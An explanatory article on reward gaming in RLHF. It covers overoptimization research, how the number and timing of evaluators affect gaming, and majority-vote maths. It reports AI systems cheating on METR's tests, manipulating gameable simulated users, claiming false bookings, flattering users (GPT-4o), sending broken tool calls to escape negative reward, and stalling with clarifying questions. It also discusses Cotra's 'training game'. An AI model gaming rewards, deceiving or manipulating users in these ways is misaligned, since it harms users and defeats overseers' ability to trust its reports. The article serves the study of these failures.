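# How the number of human evaluators and the timing of their judgements affect reward gaming in AI training

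## How is an AI system trained on human judgements, and how can it game them?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its output. Developers use it when nobody can write down a rule for a good answer but most people can tell which of two answers is better. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) reports that RLHF had by then become the main way of adapting large language models, including GPT-4 and Claude, for release.

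Training pushes a system towards higher ratings, which it can earn without doing good work. How often that happens depends partly on how many people judge, who they are, when and for how long they judge, and whether anyone can change a reward after new facts emerge.

Suppose a customer wants a laptop with an HDMI port for giving presentations. A shop's AI assistant tells her that the laptop she is looking at has one, when it doesn't. She buys it and gives the chat five stars, but a week later she can't connect it to a projector. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports nearly the same case in a simulated shop, where a model trained on end-of-conversation ratings claimed 8K resolution for two products that lacked it.

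### From a preference to a changed model

The model can already write before RLHF starts, because it has learned to predict text from a very large collection and then to imitate example answers written by people. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard steps that follow.

The developer first samples two replies to the same prompt from the model being trained, which researchers call the policy (a rule that turns situations into actions or replies). An evaluator then picks the better reply. Developers ask for comparisons because comparing replies is much easier than writing an ideal one.

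Training needs far more judgements than people can supply, so the developer fits a reward model, a second model that predicts how evaluators would score a new output. It is often a pretrained language model with its last layer swapped for one that puts out a single number. The usual link between those numbers and the evaluators' choices is the Bradley-Terry model. If $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are the scores of two replies, then

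$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

If the false answer ("yes, it has HDMI") scores 2 and the honest answer scores 1, the gap is 1 and the formula gives about 0.73, so the model predicts that about 73 in 100 evaluators will prefer the false answer. To fit the model, the developer starts with the evaluators' choices and looks for the scores that make those choices most probable. If 73 of 100 choices favour the false answer, the gap is ln(73/27), or about 1; if 90 do, it is about 2.2. Only the gap affects the predictions, so scores of 12 and 11 would fit as well as 2 and 1.

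The formula does not include the port itself. It treats disagreement between evaluators as random variation around the reply's true quality. If most evaluators make the same mistake, the formula counts that mistake as quality in the reward.

In the last step the developer adjusts the policy so that its replies score well, with a penalty for drifting from where it started:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

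The first term is the average score of the replies $y$ that the policy $\pi$ gives to prompts $x$. The second term uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, typically the model as it stood before this step. The divergence is zero if nothing has changed, and $\tau$ sets how heavily each unit of it is penalized. According to Liu and colleagues, the penalty is there because the reward model is imperfect, and a policy trained without it may exploit the reward model's flaws instead of improving.

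When there are only two possible replies and their scores differ by 1, the best policy multiplies the original odds of the higher-scoring reply by $e^{1/\tau}$. Suppose the false answer scores higher and the assistant starts out giving it 10% of the time. The best policy gives it 23% of the time at $\tau = 1$, 45% at $\tau = 0.5$, and 94% at $\tau = 0.2$. The penalty limits how far the policy moves but doesn't change the direction, so the shop gets more false answers than before at every setting.

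### When the score and the quality part

Reward gaming, also called reward hacking, means getting high reward in a way the designers would reject if they understood it. Sometimes the evaluators are wrong about the output, as the laptop buyer was. Casper and colleagues describe an older case in which a robotic hand was trained to grasp an object. The evaluators saw only flat renderings of the scene and could not tell whether the hand had reached the object or was only in front of it, so the hand learned to move into their line of sight instead of towards the object. In other cases the evaluators are right, but the reward model generalises wrongly from their judgements. If longer answers were mostly better in the comparisons, the reward model may give higher scores for length itself, and the policy then learns to pad its answers.

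Overoptimization is the point in training after which the measured reward keeps rising while true quality falls. It is easy to confuse with overfitting, but Lambert distinguishes the two in *Lecture 9*, part of a course on RLHF. An overfitted model does worse on fresh examples of the same test. An overoptimized model gets better at the test, including on fresh examples, but the test no longer tracks what the developer wanted.

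Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this carefully in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to score every stage of training would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human evaluators. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on most of those labels, optimised a policy against a proxy, and scored the result with both models. As optimisation continued, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first, then levelled off and fell.

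They optimised in two ways: with reinforcement learning, and with best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy as it is, draws *n* replies and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they found that the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

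Here $\alpha$ stands for the early gain and $\beta$ for the later damage, and each method has its own values. With made-up values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, best-of-n peaks at $d = 2$, which takes about 150 replies per prompt, and the whole gain is gone by $d = 4$. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it held when they later ran the experiment up to *n* = 60,000.

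Random noise in the proxy score would slow the rise in true quality, but it would not be enough to make quality fall. If the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance, then quality rises on average by half a point for every extra point of proxy score. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to the policy moving to kinds of output that the reward model did not see in its training data, where the reward model's scores become less and less meaningful. More evaluators can average out noise, but they can't help with outputs that nobody has shown them.

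In this experiment, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance. Above that, every increase brought better gold scores and less overoptimization. Four times as much data made a substantial difference, but going over the same data four times changed nothing. The drift penalty helped no more than stopping training early, because the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, though this result may be sensitive to the training settings. Gao and colleagues also calculated, but did not test, that refitting the reward model on fresh comparisons *k* times during training would add $\beta d \log k$ to the final gold score under reinforcement learning. That is one argument for collecting judgements during training as well as before it.

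Gao and colleagues' experiment leaves out mistakes by human evaluators, which they call its main limitation. The gold model's score was the definition of quality, so it could not be wrong. The curve therefore shows the effect of a reward model misreading its evaluators, but not of evaluators misjudging the output. In the laptop example, another hundred thousand comparisons from customers who have not opened the box would only increase the reward model's confidence in the wrong answer.

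The rise and fall has held up in later work. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, with no separate reward model. They used the verdicts of another AI model, GPT-4, as their measure of true quality. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) starts from the same curve and examines a practical question it leaves open: how much drift a developer should allow for a given number of comparisons.

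Frontier models still game their scoring. In June 2026 METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates them independently, tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol had, for instance, packed exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal a hidden set of tests, and in another task it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The estimate depended on what METR did with such runs:

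| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours |
| Discard them | about 71 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours |

METR considered none of these a robust measurement. The tasks take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, so the highest figure is far longer than any task in the suite. Because these were software tasks and METR was testing the model, not training it, the result is weak evidence about human evaluators, though it is good evidence that a 2026 model will game a score. Lambert sees the same problem behind this kind of exploit and the flattery of the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. Users' thumbs-up ratings were part of the reward for that update.

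### What a developer can change about the judging

If the shop asks more customers, even a thousand, to rate the same false answer about the laptop before any of them has the machine, the average stays near five stars and only becomes more precise. This is a shared error, a mistake that evaluators tend to make together, so averaging does not remove it.

It could ask different people. One paid rater with the specification sheet would catch what the thousand customers missed, and another AI model with access to the sheet might too. Hiring more evaluators often brings in new kinds of people as well, which makes it hard to tell whether a change in the results came from the number of evaluators or from who they were.

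It could also give each evaluator more deliberation time, which is the time they spend on one judgement. Casper and colleagues point out that evaluators often earn a fixed sum per example, which gives them a reason to hurry. Ten minutes is enough to look up a port, but thinking for longer won't help the customer find out whether the hinge will break in March.

Judgements also differ in how much of the outcome the evaluator has seen. Immediate feedback, such as the five stars, is given at the end of the interaction, before its consequences are known. Hindsight feedback is given after the evaluator has seen the consequences, real or simulated. Here it would be the customer's rating after the episode with the projector. Foresight approval is a judgement of how useful the answer will be later, made without seeing what it led to. For example, a hardware specialist might read the chat and mark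 it down because the customer will be stuck without a port. The quality of that judgement depends on how accurate the specialist's forecast is.

Liang and colleagues explain that the customer's forecast is a poor basis for reward because her rating depends on her beliefs about the laptop, which she got from the assistant. The assistant can therefore raise its reward by changing her beliefs without changing the laptop. In their scoring, the buyer's utility is −1 if her purchase lacks the required feature, 0 if she buys nothing, and up to 1 if her purchase is suitable, depending on whether she overpaid. The HDMI sale received the best possible rating but gave her the worst possible utility, while an honest "no" that lost the sale would have left her at 0.

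Finally, the developer decides when the reward reaches training. The shop can update the policy on the five stars the same night, or hold the reward back until the return period is over. It can also update that night and use retroactive correction, which means changing the reward for a past action once later review shows what the action was. The discovery lag is the week before the shop learns about the missing port, and every update that uses the five stars during that week rewards the lie.

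"Slower feedback" can mean any of these, and they don't always occur together. An evaluator can study a chat for an hour and still judge it before the laptop ships. The customer at the projector needs only about two seconds to judge it, but does so after the laptop has arrived.

So far the policy has not needed to understand its evaluators. False answers scored well and became more common one reply at a time, without any planning over several steps. Cotra (2022), in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, describes a more capable policy that is "playing the training game". Such a policy makes its behaviour look as desirable as possible to the people who control its reward, and knowingly disregards their intent whenever following it would mean less reward. The term refers to a strategy, so it can apply whether the policy pursues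 reward for its own sake or collects it while pursuing another goal.

In the essay's *Appendices*, Cotra considers two separate remedies, better-informed evaluators and a wider variety of evaluators. Cotra expects both to change how such a policy earns its reward, but not to make honesty always the best strategy. If the shop's evaluators had the specification sheet, the policy would stop inventing ports and move on to claims that the sheet does not cover.

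## What happens when training rewards users' immediate approval?

Developers like to train on users' reactions partly because they are free and partly because there are so many of them. Cursor makes a code editor with a feature called Tab, which predicts the programmer's next edit. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) reports that Tab handles over 400 million requests a day.

Users also know what they wanted. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, argue that users are the best judges of replies to their own questions, which may concern subjects that paid raters don't know. The drawback is that nobody checks users' work, and some of them click at random. Cai and Li write the chance that a user picks reply A over reply B as

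$$P(\text{user picks } A) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \eta\,\big(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)$$

Here $p$ is the share of all people who would prefer A, and $\eta$ is the user's attentiveness, from 0 (choosing at random) to 1. The developer can estimate $\eta$ by showing users one reply from a stronger model and one from a weaker model and counting how often each user picks the stronger model's reply. Dropping the careless users then removes noise, but not errors that most users share. If most customers would believe the assistant about the HDMI port, a customer who believes it counts as attentive.

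Immediate feedback can work well when users can see what they are judging. A programmer accepts a code suggestion from Tab by pressing a key. In Jain's simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and making no suggestion earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for a suggestion is $0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$, so the model gains only from suggestions with a better than 25% chance of acceptance. After training, Tab made 21% fewer suggestions with a 28% higher acceptance rate. For the same number of requests, users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had far fewer to reject. Jain reports no gaming. A short piece of code is hard to misrepresent to the person reading it, although a suggestion would still count as accepted if it contained a bug that surfaced a month later.

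### Training on simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) chose four kinds of conversation in which they expected users' reactions to be a poor measure of the quality of the AI's responses.

| Conversation | Why a bad reply can win approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | The user wants support for a harmful habit, such as gambling or theft | To encourage the habit, sometimes with practical tips |
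| Booking help | The booking tool fails, and the user can't see that | To claim success, ignore the failure or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on a risky step | The user is unsure, and has a good experience if they take the step | To leave out the risks, so that more users take it |
| Political questions | The question gives away the user's opinion | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

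The four kinds came in 28 variants, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations for them. The model being trained was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already gone through safety training. The same model also played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10, except in the conversations about a risky step. Williams and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini for those because the smaller model did not play the user realistically.

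Williams and colleagues trained the policy with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which needs only "good" and "bad" labels and therefore suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. In each round, the policy held a batch of conversations, and they trained it on the best-rated sixteenth as thumbs-ups and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-downs. The updated policy then started the next round. They fitted no separate reward model, so the gaming came from the ratings themselves rather than from a second model's errors in predicting them, as it did in Gao and colleagues' experiment.

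This procedure samples replies at random and reinforces whatever users rated highly, without searching for manipulation. The starting model behaved almost without fault, apart from some bad advice on risky steps and a tendency to agree with users about politics. Yet harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme as training went on. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery addiction wondered about selling medicine from her pharmacy to pay for tickets. The trained model called this a temporary loan and told her how to keep the stock count from revealing the missing medicine. Williams and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

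The booking conversations resemble the laptop case because a false confirmation gets a good rating before the user can discover that there is no ticket. Users also tend to give a bad rating when the assistant honestly reports that a booking failed, even though the assistant did nothing wrong.

### How a model can single out 2% of users

So far every simulated user gave feedback that the policy could game. That is plausible for bookings, where nobody can see the failed tool call, but much less plausible for therapy, because many people would rather hear a hard truth than have a therapist encourage their drinking. Williams and colleagues therefore split the therapy users into a "gameable" group, who rewarded encouragement, and a group who did not. The policy received notes on each user, including character traits. These notes suggested that a therapist could easily persuade the gameable users,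 and described the others as independent.

Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the policy learned to encourage harmful habits in those users while continuing to give the rest appropriate advice. The effect showed little sign of weakening as the share of gameable users shrank.

A made-up example shows how training can reward encouraging gameable users even when they are few. Suppose encouragement raises the rating by 4 points with a gameable user and lowers it by 4 with anyone else. If a policy can't tell users apart, encouragement raises its average rating only when more than half of them are gameable. But suppose a phrase such as "trusts the therapist completely" appears in the notes on 90% of gameable users and 1% of the others. If 200 of 10,000 users are gameable, the phrase appears in the notes on 180 of them and 98 of the other 9,800. About 65% of the users with the phrase are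 gameable, so encouraging everyone with the phrase raises their ratings by 1.2 points on average. Encouragement could still raise ratings with a smaller gameable share if the cue were reliable enough.

The cue that marks a user as gameable can be arbitrary. In follow-up tests where half the users were gameable, Williams and colleagues replaced the character traits with a favourite colour, red for gameable users and blue for the others, and the policy learned the harmful behaviour faster than before. They suspect that the word "gullible" had been making the safety-trained model more careful. When they removed every difference from the opening message, the policy used the conversation itself to distinguish the two groups, though less accurately. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

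This kind of gaming is hard to find with general tests. Williams and colleagues ran their trained models through public benchmarks for toxicity and for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). Even the models trained only on gameable users often scored about the same as before training, and the model trained with 2% gameable users showed no difference. The test questions don't contain the cues that set off the behaviour. To find the gaming, a developer would have to test on conversations like those in training.

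Targeting also depends on the evaluator being the user. When a paid rater judges the reply instead, the policy usually has no information about that rater, so the only tricks that can raise its reward are those that work on raters in general. An anonymous panel prevents targeting in the same way.

### Safety data and AI judges as remedies

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix standard safety data into every round of training. This reduced the harmful behaviour only a little, even when safety data made up 75% of the total. But it improved the benchmark scores, so a developer relying on them would have believed the remedy had worked.

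Their second remedy was to have GPT-4o-mini veto harmful conversations before training. They tried a plain instruction, a set of written principles, and a five-point harm scale with a low cut-off. They also tried using the vetoed conversations as negative examples instead of discarding them. The vetoes often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best.

In the booking help task, a veto stopped the false confirmations, but the policy learned to discourage users from booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The judge let many of these replies through, even though it could see the failed tool call and its instructions listed hidden errors as an example of deception. This behaviour is also harder to discover later than a false confirmation, because a user who gives up on the trip never finds out that the booking tool was broken.

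The judge did better on therapy and politics, where the conversations it passed were much milder than average. Yet a policy trained only on those conversations still learned to produce harmful ones. One likely reason is that the judge's veto removes the worst conversations, but users' ratings still determine which of the rest count as good. If users prefer more encouragement to less, the remaining conversations they rate highest are the ones the judge came closest to rejecting.

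When Williams and colleagues asked a trained therapy model to reason in writing before it replied, it nearly always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. They caution that this reasoning may not reflect how the model arrives at its answer, so it is weak evidence of an intention to manipulate.

All of these experiments used simulated users, and some of the simulation was deliberately unrealistic. The booking tool always failed, and users who took the risky step then had a good experience and rated the assistant well. Williams and colleagues tested whether this kind of training *can* produce targeted manipulation, so their results can't be used to estimate how often it would happen with real people. The result about the 2% assumes that a few real users reward harmful encouragement and that something in their conversations distinguishes them from other users. Both assumptions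 seem plausible. Williams and colleagues decided against a trial with real users because it would have been expensive and, in settings like these, ethically doubtful. They also tried conversations of up to ten turns, but training became too unstable to show whether longer exchanges lead to worse manipulation.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI saw a milder form of the problem among real users after it released a GPT-4o update, which it later withdrew. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

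OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, based on criteria such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. OpenAI still describes this signal as often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer the more agreeable reply. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes in the update together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

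If the total reward is a weighted sum, the new signal did not need a large weight to do this. Suppose a flattering reply loses 1 point on the primary signal and gains 3 on the thumbs signal. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, flattery lowers the total reward by 0.6 points, but with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, it raises the total by 0.2. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI gave no weights. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial alone, so we can't tell from this episode how much of the flattery came from the thumbs signal.

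OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its offline tests, which score a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good, but none of its release tests tracked sycophancy. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it, but this was weak reassurance because OpenAI's A/B measures include the rate of thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs, and a model that has learned to win thumbs-ups will do well on that measure.

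Some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they did not name sycophancy as the fault. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impression and the users' reactions. It released the update and later called that the wrong decision.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and it reached everyone the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. OpenAI took about three days to discover the problem, at a time when 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

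In that first post, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to change its methods to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". Three months later, OpenAI wrote in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it had changed how it used feedback and was improving how it measured long-term usefulness. It gave no figures and did not describe the measure, but it mentioned paying attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. Return visits are a later signal than a thumbs-up, but people may also return to an assistant that flatters them.

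OpenAI has been more specific about other remedies. It scored replies for sycophancy on conversations resembling real use and made that score part of the reward, according to the document it published with GPT-5, quoted in *GPT-5s Are Alive*. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that an October update, made with more than 170 mental-health experts, cut the share of replies falling short of its standards in sensitive conversations by 65–80%. Both remedies apply a different standard to the reply itself. They may well reduce flattery, but they don't measure how satisfied users are months later, which OpenAI had promised to weight.

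### Hearts at Meta

Meta has published a more controlled test of the same idea. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart emoji, or "Love reaction", that users can attach to replies from the Meta AI chatbot. Only about one reply in a thousand gets one. The researchers trained a reward model on a million replies to predict hearts, and combined it with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in the weight given to hearts, and gave each version at least a million prompts from real users.

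| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in rate of hearts | baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | baseline | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The rise in "bye" was reward gaming. People tend to leave a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The hearts were sincere, but the reward model mistakenly learned to favour "bye" itself, and the policy learned to say goodbye. When one user typed gibberish, the version with the highest weight replied with repeated farewells. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

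In their introduction, Han and colleagues report a gain of up to 28% with helpfulness and safety maintained. But the version that gained 28% lost 16% on helpfulness and repeatedly said goodbye. Their description better fits the milder version, which they considered the healthier balance. Safety scores fell by similar amounts in both. The heart model tended to give low scores to justified refusals, since people rarely put a heart on a refusal. It was also poor at telling factual replies from false ones, so it would not have caught the assistant's claim about the HDMI port.

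Han and colleagues chose hearts because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week. Giving hearts at a rate 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8% better odds of staying. But in the live test, the share of replies that received hearts rose by only 0.028 percentage points, from 0.1% to 0.128%. If the correlation were entirely causal, this rise would improve the odds of staying by about 0.02%. Training on hearts could also break the correlation, because a heart given for a well-timed goodbye may be a weaker sign of satisfaction than hearts were before. They list retention and trust among the signals to try next. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) follows up on their work by predicting several named behaviours over several lengths of time, so that a developer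 can see which behaviour a hack exploits and penalize it.

### Live signals without a reward model

If the reward model caused the goodbyes, the developer might do better to train directly on users' reactions. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) argues for this approach in a video recommender because real reactions reflect what users want, so they are harder to game. In live tests, training on user signals raised watch time by 0.610% and video views by 0.647%, compared with 0.537% and 0.505% when using a reward model. These gains are small, and engagement measures can't show whether people were glad to have watched more.

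Cursor's later work shows that a model can also game users' live reactions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor trains Composer, its model for larger coding tasks. Cursor turns users' responses into rewards, updates the model, tests it and releases it again, as often as every five hours. In an A/B test, this training raised the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the user's code by 2.28% and cut dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%.

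The training also produced two reward hacks. Composer often has to call tools, for instance to read a file, and Cursor at first discarded every training example with an invalid call. Composer learned to send a deliberately broken call when it was likely to fail at a task, because a discarded example could not earn a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. Later, Composer began to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it could not lose reward for code it had not written. Edits would have become rare if this had continued, so Cursor changed the reward again.

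Jackson and colleagues argue that hacks are a bigger risk in live training but harder for a model to get away with. A simulated test records a higher score for a model that cheats, whereas people with work to do notice when the code is missing, and each hack then serves as a bug report. The argument has some merit, particularly for code, which users can run. But it assumes, as they acknowledge, that the reward captures what users want, and in both hacks the reward failed to do so. Cursor's engineers caught the clarifying-question hack through monitoring, so the protection came partly from people who were looking at more than the reward.

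Composer's users also judge later than someone who clicks a thumbs-up. They usually do so within an hour of the suggested edit, after they have had some chance to use it. Jackson and colleagues expect this delay to grow as coding models take on longer tasks. Cursor would then get feedback less often, but each judgement would be clearer because the user would be looking at finished work.

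## Does adding evaluators make the reward harder to game?

Averaging the judgements of more evaluators reduces the effect of mistakes that people make independently, such as misreading a sentence or clicking the wrong button. It doesn't remove errors that the evaluators share, and training tends to move the policy towards replies that score higher because of those errors.

A developer can add evaluators by enlarging the pool while each reply still gets a single judgement, as with ChatGPT's thumbs-up clicks, or by having several people judge the same reply and combining their answers. The second case is easier to analyse.

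### What averaging removes

Several customers might score the same reply from the shop's assistant. Each score is the reply's true quality plus an error. The error of evaluator $i$ is $e_i = c + u_i$, where $c$ is the same for every evaluator and $u_i$ is personal. A shared mistaken belief that the laptop has an HDMI port contributes to $c$, while one person's bad mood contributes to $u_i$.

If each evaluator's error has variance $s^2$, and the errors of any two evaluators on the same reply have correlation $r$, then $c$ has variance $rs^2$ and each $u_i$ has variance $(1-r)s^2$. Averaging leaves $c$ untouched, because every score contains the same $c$. It divides the variance of the personal part by the number of evaluators, $n$:

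$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{average error}) = s^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{n}\right)$$

With $s = 1$ and $r = 0.2$, the variance is 1.00 for one evaluator, 0.36 for five and 0.23 for twenty-five, and it never drops below 0.20. The first four extra evaluators reduce the variance by 0.64, and the next twenty reduce it by only 0.13.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove the same formula for panels of AI judges and use it to show that a panel of $n$ evaluators is equivalent to $n/(1+(n-1)r)$ independent ones. At $r = 0.2$, twenty-five evaluators are equivalent to 4.3 independent ones, and a panel of any size is equivalent to at most five. Customers who know about the HDMI port only from the assistant have an $r$ close to 1, so a thousand of them are equivalent to about one independent evaluator.

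### What training does with the error that is left

Suppose the assistant writes 100 equally good replies and the developer keeps the one with the highest average score. The scores differ only because of the panel's errors, so the developer keeps the reply the panel overrates most. If the errors are normally distributed, the largest of the 100 errors averages about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean.

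| Evaluators | Variance of the average error | Overrating of the best-scored of 100 | Part of the overrating that all evaluators share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.5 | 20% |
| 5 | 0.36 | 1.5 | 56% |
| 25 | 0.23 | 1.2 | 86% |
| No limit | 0.20 | 1.1 | 100% |

The last column is the shared variance divided by the total variance, $r/(r + (1-r)/n)$. A bigger panel has a smaller error, but its members share a larger fraction of that error.

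Afrin and Shihab prove an upper limit that also covers many other error distributions. If the developer picks from $K$ replies and the panel's average error has variance $v$, the expected overrating is at most $\sqrt{2v\ln K}$, leaving aside any offset that applies equally to every reply to the same prompt. For 100 replies, the limit is about 3 standard deviations. It grows slowly with $K$, but a large increase in $K$ can still outweigh the benefit of a larger panel. Among 10,000 replies, the largest normally distributed error averages about 3.9 standard deviations. A panel of twenty-five would then overrate the winner by 1.9 points, more than a panel of five does with 100 replies.

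Overrating alone makes selection less effective but doesn't make the replies worse. If the 100 replies also differ in quality, with a standard deviation of 1, the reply that a single evaluator scores highest is on average 1.8 points better than a typical one. Five evaluators raise this to 2.2, twenty-five to 2.3, and perfect scores would give 2.5. Adding evaluators always helps here, but by less each time.

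But that calculation assumes that errors are unrelated to quality. A false claim about a port raises the score while lowering the quality, so choosing the highest score can make the replies worse, even when more scores are averaged. The correlation also depends on the replies being judged. A developer may measure $r = 0.2$ on ordinary replies, and the policy may then learn a trick that fools nearly everyone, for which $r$ is close to 1.

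Afrin and Shihab prove that disagreement among evaluators can't reveal such tricks. If five evaluators all give a reply five stars, it may deserve five, or it may deserve two and they all overrated it by three. The scores are identical in both cases, so the developer needs something from outside the panel, such as the laptop's specification sheet, to tell them apart. A stronger AI judge is only a partial substitute, because its own errors look exactly like errors that the whole panel shares.

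### Majority votes can make a trick more profitable

Developers often ask evaluators which of two replies is better and take the majority's answer. The usual argument for this is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If each voter is right more than half the time, and the voters err independently, then the majority's accuracy rises toward 100% as the group grows.

With five evaluators who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right when three, four or five of them are:

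$$10(0.7)^3(0.3)^2 + 5(0.7)^4(0.3) + (0.7)^5 \approx 0.84$$

The theorem also implies that adding evaluators makes the majority less accurate when each evaluator is wrong more often than right. Suppose the assistant learns to back up its false claims with a convincing but invented product code, and each evaluator then picks the honest answer only 40% of the time. By the same formula, a majority of five evaluators is right about 32% of the time, which is worse than a single evaluator.

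The effect on training follows from the RLHF formulas given earlier. If the assistant gives the false answer 10% of the time before training, the reward model is fit to the majority's verdicts, and the drift penalty $\tau$ is 0.5, then training multiplies the odds that the assistant gives the false answer by the square of that answer's odds of winning the vote. With one evaluator, the false answer's odds of winning are 60 to 40, or 1.5, so the odds that the assistant gives it rise from 1:9 to 2.25:9, which is 20% of the time.

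| Evaluators per comparison | Majority right if each is right 70% of the time | Majority right if each is right 40% of the time | False answers after training, in the 40% case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% | 20% |
| 5 | 84% | 32% | 34% |
| 25 | 98% | 15% | 77% |

Adding votes makes the problem worse because the majority verdict discards the minority's votes. Four in ten evaluators saw through the product code, but in most comparisons the reward model's training data omits their objections. If the developer instead trained the reward model on every individual vote, the false answer would still win 60% of the votes however many people voted, so extra evaluators would neither amplify the trick nor stop it.

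A developer could easily miss this, because tests on ordinary replies before training would show that a panel of twenty-five is right 98% of the time. During training, the policy then shifts towards replies that the panel usually misjudges, because those receive more reward than they should.

Real evaluators also fall short of the theorem's other condition, independence. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine AI models from seven families to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each of 1,000 items, the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding any number of similar judges could not raise that figure above 2.6.

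The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of the items, and its best single member on 71.8%. Kohli calculates that the panel would have been right on about 94% if the judges' errors had been independent. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When the judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% that nine independent judges would have reached. On two related datasets, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

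Comparing the panel with the best judge is a little unfair, because a developer without the correct answers can't know which judge is best. Kohli also chose many items on which people disagree, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings that the models share. Neither point explains why the judges fail together so often. Kohli already allowed for some items being harder than others, and difficulty accounted for only 6.8% of the gap between 72% and 94%.

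### How noisy judgements lead to overoptimization

In 2023 several groups tested how inconsistent judgements affect training. Their models were much less capable than today's, but their experiments separate causes that are hard to separate in a real product.

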